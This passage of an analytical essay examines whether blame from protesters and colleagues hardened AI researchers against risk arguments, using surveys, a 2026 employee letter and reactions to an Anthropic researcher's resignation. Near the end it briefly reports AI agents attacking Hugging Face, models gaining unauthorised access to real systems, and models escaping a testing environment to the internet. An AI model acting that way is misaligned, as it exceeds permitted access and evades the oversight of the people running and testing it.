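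Grace gives good reasons to think nonresponse bias was small, at least up to 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. An informal poll suggested that about a tenth of nonrespondents might have refused because of their opinions, though she doubts the share was that high. Even if it was, with a response rate of 15 percent, they would make up 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If they all thought the danger negligible and everyone else resembled the respondents, the median estimate among those invited would be at about the 45th percentile of respondents' estimates instead of the 50th, which usually makes little difference on such a question.

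Grace's argument may hold less well in future. She has publicly discussed ways of slowing AI since 2022 and joined the protest outside Anthropic in November 2026, so researchers who resent advocates may now be more likely to recognise her name and ignore the email.

There is a larger gap in who gets invited. The survey invites researchers who published in six academic conferences and journals, and Portfolio reports that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less there. Protesters tell these staff to quit, but the series mostly covers researchers who have not been picketed, so it could largely miss a change in views at OpenAI or Anthropic. In the 2022 answers, industry researchers were more worried about AI than academics were. In 2023 the median for both groups was at least 5 percent. Field's 18 industry respondents were slightly more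 inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but a few people could account for that difference.

A comparison within the 2023 survey comes closer to separating people who had encountered the argument from people who hadn't. Grace looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. If the debate were putting off the researchers who followed it, they should have been more sceptical than those who had barely noticed it. But they may have started out more worried, since concern is a common reason for following the debate.

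Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized how the survey questions frame the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that different wordings of such questions get substantially different answers, and that these surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such biases are a serious problem for measuring how dangerous researchers think AI is, but they matter much less for a test of timing. If the wording inflates every round's estimates by the same amount, the inflation cancels out when rounds are compared.

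A change in who answers a survey doesn't cancel out, and its effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard who answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question before a talk. Their average estimate was 50.5 percent, three times that of the researchers in 2023. No plausible effect of blame on beliefs is as large as the effect of surveying people who chose to attend a talk on the subject.

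### What the 2024 answers reveal about which dangers researchers doubt

Blame should make people more willing to worry about misuse than about systems that escape control, and survey responses from December 2024 fit that prediction. According to Portfolio, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

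A researcher with no motive to play down AI risk would probably also rank fake videos above uncontrollable machines, because fake videos already exist. The gap would be evidence of hardening only if it had widened as blame spread, and had widened most among the researchers who were blamed. Support for safety research also rose. In 2016, 49 percent of researchers wanted the field to give it more priority, and in 2024, 72 percent wanted more or much more. But more safety research is the easiest remedy for a capabilities researcher to endorse, since it requires nothing of her.

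Researchers were almost evenly divided on the pace of AI. When asked what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent. These answers don't show whether those who wanted faster progress doubted the danger.

### Polls after the accusations of 2026

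All of the AI Impacts surveys predate the loudest accusations. Stop AI chained OpenAI's door two months after the last round, and Coxon resigned 21 months after it. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the argument reached "many non-experts" the week of Coxon's resignation in September. AI Impacts happened to publish its 2024 results that month, so newspapers reported them during a controversy that respondents had not known about when they answered.

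The news site Cybernews ran the first poll of researchers after that moment, a small survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian summary, reports that nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping development.

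Thirty percent of the respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Nearly half of the respondents nevertheless expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

A month of intense public accusation had evidently not turned most of these researchers against the risk arguments, but may have turned some of them. Cybernews asked different questions from AI Impacts, and with 103 respondents, a result of 40 percent could easily be 31 or 49 percent in the wider field. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face had also given researchers a strong reason to worry more, which could have hidden a backlash against Coxon and the protesters.

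Interviews give a similar impression. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Field co-wrote, 20 of 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the people Gates interviewed four years earlier were less ready to accept the risk arguments, but Gates chose almost all of them at random and asked about a different danger.

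### Weapons, and a moral limit researchers accept

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 524 replied. Fifty-eight percent of those who answered a question about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision, strongly opposed researchers working on them. This is evidence against some critics' suspicion that capabilities researchers reject blame for their work because they don't think scientists are morally responsible for what they build.

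Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to build such weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed the work, 75 percent said they would refuse to do it, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing.

So a large share of the field already accepted that some AI work is wrong, that a researcher can be responsible for taking part, and that resigning may be the right response. These researchers didn't argue that someone else would do the work if they refused, although a government that wants autonomous weapons can presumably find other people to write the software. At least for this group, the disagreement with people who blame capabilities researchers is mostly about whether capabilities research belongs in the same category.

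Strong opposition fell to 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics, which suggests that the researchers objected most when killing was the purpose of the work and least when it was a distant consequence. A capabilities researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see her own work as similar to logistics, or as not comparable to any of these projects. If she came to believe the risk arguments, she would have to see it as considerably closer to weapons work, so an accuser who persuades her of the danger may not need to change her ethical views.

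Most of these people could also refuse to build weapons without giving up much. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and an academic who specialises in image recognition can turn down weapons work without changing the rest of her career. To satisfy critics of capabilities research, she would have to give up that career. In 2019 a large minority said they would resign over weapons work, but the question was hypothetical, and for most of them the answer didn't affect their current job.

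## Company researchers who make the charge themselves

The AI Impacts surveys reach few people who work at frontier companies, although protesters blame those people most directly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Other employees responded in public posts and in messages that reporters saw. Their responses are the best available record of how company researchers respond when a colleague blames them. They had already been arguing about a milder version of the charge for a year.

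### Asking worried employees to say so

Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addressed people who join frontier companies to make AI safer. They argued that many of these people think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of power, and would prefer a ban on AGI. In their view, these employees should say so publicly, and add that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous systems until somebody knew how to do it safely. The employees wouldn't have to resign or call the industry insane. They could say they would cooperate if enough others did, and would otherwise try to win the race.

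This charge is about silence, so an employee could answer it without quitting. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind still objected in the comments under the post. The researcher doubted that a few safety staff would change anything by speaking out when Geoffrey Hinton had already done so and the chief executives had not. More than 50 employees, out of thousands, being willing to ask for everybody to be shut down, themselves included, would have left the researcher "pretty shocked". The researcher thought a memo to colleagues seemed more promising, because it would reach the people who build the models without embarrassing the company in the press.

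The DeepMind researcher also described the limits on what staff can say. A large company lets employees talk to journalists if it trusts them to be careful, and its press office often insists on being able to edit podcasts. Someone who repeatedly ignored instructions might be fired, but the researcher worried more that senior managers would come to see safety staff as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. Anyone who represents a big company in public is probably holding something back.

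One critic replied that a dozen respected people inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The critic was uneasy about alignment researchers who stayed on condition that they never said they wished the world would stop. To the critic, this began to look like misleading people in support of "the mad scientists who are gambling with all our lives". In this view, alignment researchers are complicit in the race because companies use their work to excuse it.

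This is a severe accusation, but the DeepMind researcher took it calmly, saying it didn't feel like "that big a deal". The researcher thought the job was good for the world, both through the research itself and by making the company safer, and agreed that anyone very worried about AI should join a frontier company only if doing so reduced the risk on balance. In these replies the researcher did not question the danger, but a safety researcher could hardly use that defense, since it would make the job pointless. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of how a pretraining engineer would respond.

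A person who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind described a "miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though there was often nothing definite to be afraid of. At one point this person hardly cared about keeping their job at OpenAI, but was still scared of angering people enough to lose it. If this fear was common, employees' silence was poor evidence that they rejected the charge.

### The letter of July 2026

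In late July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced the text the next day, when 1,224 people had signed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

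Many of the signatories lead capabilities research or the companies that do it. They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz also quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the names with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn |
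|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The number of signatories kept growing. In September it was nearly 1,400, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy*, a Czech report that draws on CNN.

The other 96 percent didn't necessarily disagree. The totals presumably include accountants and sales staff, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. But the list also can't rule out that the protests hardened some staff against the risk arguments. If 10 percent of a company's staff signed, 60 percent agreed but never got round to signing, and 30 percent had hardened, the list would look the same as if all the non-signers agreed.

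Signing also committed people to less than the headlines suggested. The signatories didn't ask anybody to slow down yet, and they admitted no fault. Mowshowitz considered this deliberate and wise, since someone could sign without holding any particular view about extinction. Nate Soares, whose *Request* had asked researchers to stop pushing the frontier, called the letter "softpedaling". He wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it as experts disagree about AI. More than twenty times as many people signed as the DeepMind researcher's guess of 50, but this doesn't refute the guess, because they signed something much milder than a request to be shut down.

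Some signatories went further in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Geoff Penington, who looks for improvements in training at OpenAI, said he used to wish big ones were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping, and promised followers who want faster progress that any pause would not be permanent. They could all sign because the letter didn't specify what signatories should personally do about the danger.

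### What Coxon said

Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his posts. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called accepting this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that preventing a global race might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

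He finished by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The first option relies on the replaceability claim. He didn't try to refute that claim, and didn't need to, because an engineer who would be replaced if she resigned can still join her colleagues in demanding different conditions.

Coxon's accusation was narrower than much of the reporting suggested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure, not fake. According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*,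 a Polish summary, he told CNN that today's models might do serious damage to infrastructure but aren't clever enough to wipe people out. He was worried about systems that improve themselves, which he expected soon.

He also rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he revealed no secrets and only said publicly what researchers say to one another. The closest he came to accusing anyone of dishonesty was saying that executives and senior researchers sound more measured in public than in private. A later Axios article, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), says he "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices, which is stronger than what he had told Axios three weeks earlier.

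It would be hard to argue that Coxon was motivated by money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and a slowdown would presumably have made the equity he still owned in OpenAI less valuable.

A friend recalled once trying to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon had worried about superintelligence since reading Nick Bostrom's book on it at school, but he stayed because he assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary, and he thought of the early years as a "warm-up". He kept noticing when members of OpenAI's safety team left, though, and years later he made much the same argument to others.

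### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

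In the parts of his reply that reporters quoted, Hubinger justifies staying only by his belief that "Anthropic is trying its best". The Next Web plausibly interprets this as accepting the race argument, though he didn't say so. Anybody who agrees with Coxon about the danger and the missing plan needs another reason to keep working at Anthropic, and the company's effort is a weak one, because a company can try its best at something nobody should attempt. An alignment researcher has a better reason, which is that his job is to find the missing plan.

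Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, said that the most senior staff are the most concerned and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he remains at Anthropic to reduce the chance of extinction.

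The New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times republished, quoted similar private messages from Anthropic employees. One wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that it was good that Coxon "took the group chat public". The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, six of whom said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all".

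Some employees had begun to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started as an informal project to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments" together. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's posts. She recognised that people might be wondering whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Joep Meindertsma of Pause AI had suggested that people accept the danger more easily when they can act on it. The coalition gives researchers who accept the charge but can't face resigning a way to act without ending their careers.

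They seem to have real leverage. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also say they helped move the company toward supporting regulation. An executive who changes course to keep his scientists evidently doesn't think he could replace them easily, which counts against the argument of any researcher who says somebody else would do the work. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats the firings as a sign that the company has limited tolerance for dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

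### Colleagues who disagreed

Other researchers, who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian summary of the BBC's report, says that some answered the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa".

They complained first that the warnings lack detail. Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons but hadn't explained how that would happen. A former OpenAI employee who had known him there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with few specifics and little evidence. This is a fair criticism of Coxon's posts. A chemist who warned that a factory might poison a city would have to name the chemical and say how it could leak. Coxon could answer that nobody can describe exactly how a more intelligent opponent would win, just as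 a weak chess player can't name the move that will beat him. But the same answer could defend any warning about a superior intelligence, even a mistaken one, so it can't replace evidence that such a system is close or would become an opponent.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, objected more specifically that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent doesn't depend on inevitability, and many people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2 percent chance of crashing. Fraser's point is still a valid objection to anyone who presents the shutdown argument as a proof, because that argument applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead and that their designers have failed to limit.

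Rishub Jain worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety company, Sampura Research, in the summer of 2026. He attributed some of the mockery to the idea being old. People at AI companies, he said, did not wake up that week thinking, "Oh no, AI will kill everyone." He said experts' views are much more nuanced than the public argument, and pointed to concrete risks that need to be prevented now, such as users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards. Someone who thinks this way can work on safety full time and still find Coxon's posts unhelpful, because they draw attention away from problems that engineers know how to work on.

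These are serious reasons, and blame is a poor explanation for them. Researchers gave similar ones to Vael Gates in early 2022. Jain had also left DeepMind and founded a safety company, so Coxon's appeal to company researchers didn't apply to him. Laughing at Coxon might still be a way of disparaging an accuser, and the psychologists' finding about meat-eaters and vegetarians suggests that this could replace hardening. But people also laugh at claims they have heard for years and find silly.

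### The break-ins, the hiring and the messenger

Most visible responses from frontier companies accepted that AI might be catastrophic and disagreed only about what a worried employee should do. Employees there evidently didn't generally harden in response to the blame. This doesn't show that blame from a colleague is harmless, because three other things could explain the pattern.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and models at Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Meta's models had also escaped their testing environment and reached the internet. Nine of the employees who spoke to the New York Times said that staff at three companies met after the Hugging Face disclosure to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was advancing too fast.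 The letter followed within days. Joe Benton, who had competed alongside Coxon for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team in late August. Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared the day before Coxon posted, and hours before the post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

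So the concern came before the accusation. Coxon said the same of himself, describing his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that "kind of snapped" after incidents like the Hugging Face attack. In the 2025 discussion about speaking out, one participant argued that politicians took AI seriously after ChatGPT because they could see what it did, and that a few brave speakers had little to do with it. Engineers in 2026 may also have been influenced more by what they saw than by speakers. If so, the incidents could have hidden a small backlash against Coxon, as they could have in the Cybernews poll.

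The companies also attract people who already accept the risk arguments. Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and its staff were about five times as likely as Google DeepMind's to sign the July letter. Hubinger, Marks and Steele all work on safety, so the people who agreed most publicly were mostly not the ones whose work Coxon had called dangerous. Safety staff, and people who justify their jobs by the race argument, would probably have denied little of the blame, whoever it came from.

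Finally, researchers may listen more readily to a colleague. Coxon had done the work he criticised for three years, so nobody could plausibly complain that he didn't understand AI, and he had given up money to speak out. In the 2025 discussion, an outside critic accused "mad scientists" of gambling with everyone's lives, in nearly Coxon's words, and changed hardly anything. But the comparison is rough and can't show how much the messenger mattered, because the outsider was more insulting and wrote ten months before the Hugging Face attack. Even the friend who asked Coxon to leave pretraining, apparently without being rude, didn't persuade him.

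An insider's credibility also has limits. Coxon decided on his own to resign, then took advice from people in the AI safety community, and nonprofits that had warned of catastrophe for years quickly spread his posts. People who want faster progress called his exit part of a coordinated plot. An engineer inclined to distrust safety advocates could discount his criticism by deciding that he had become one of them.

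These reactions also come from an unusual set of workplaces. According to Mowshowitz, SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, was the one conspicuous absence from the July letter. Its engineers may have doubted the danger, feared their employer or never been asked. The New York Times reported no messages from them either. At a company where managers treat loss of control as a joke, a researcher who resigned as Coxon did would have far fewer colleagues willing to say he was right.

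Academics are even further removed from the charge, since they could not sign a letter for company employees and most have never had a close colleague resign over the danger of their shared work. Some also distrust the companies more than they distrust the protesters. Ball responded to the controversy in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* by saying that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A professor who agrees with him would see Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason to discount what Coxon says.
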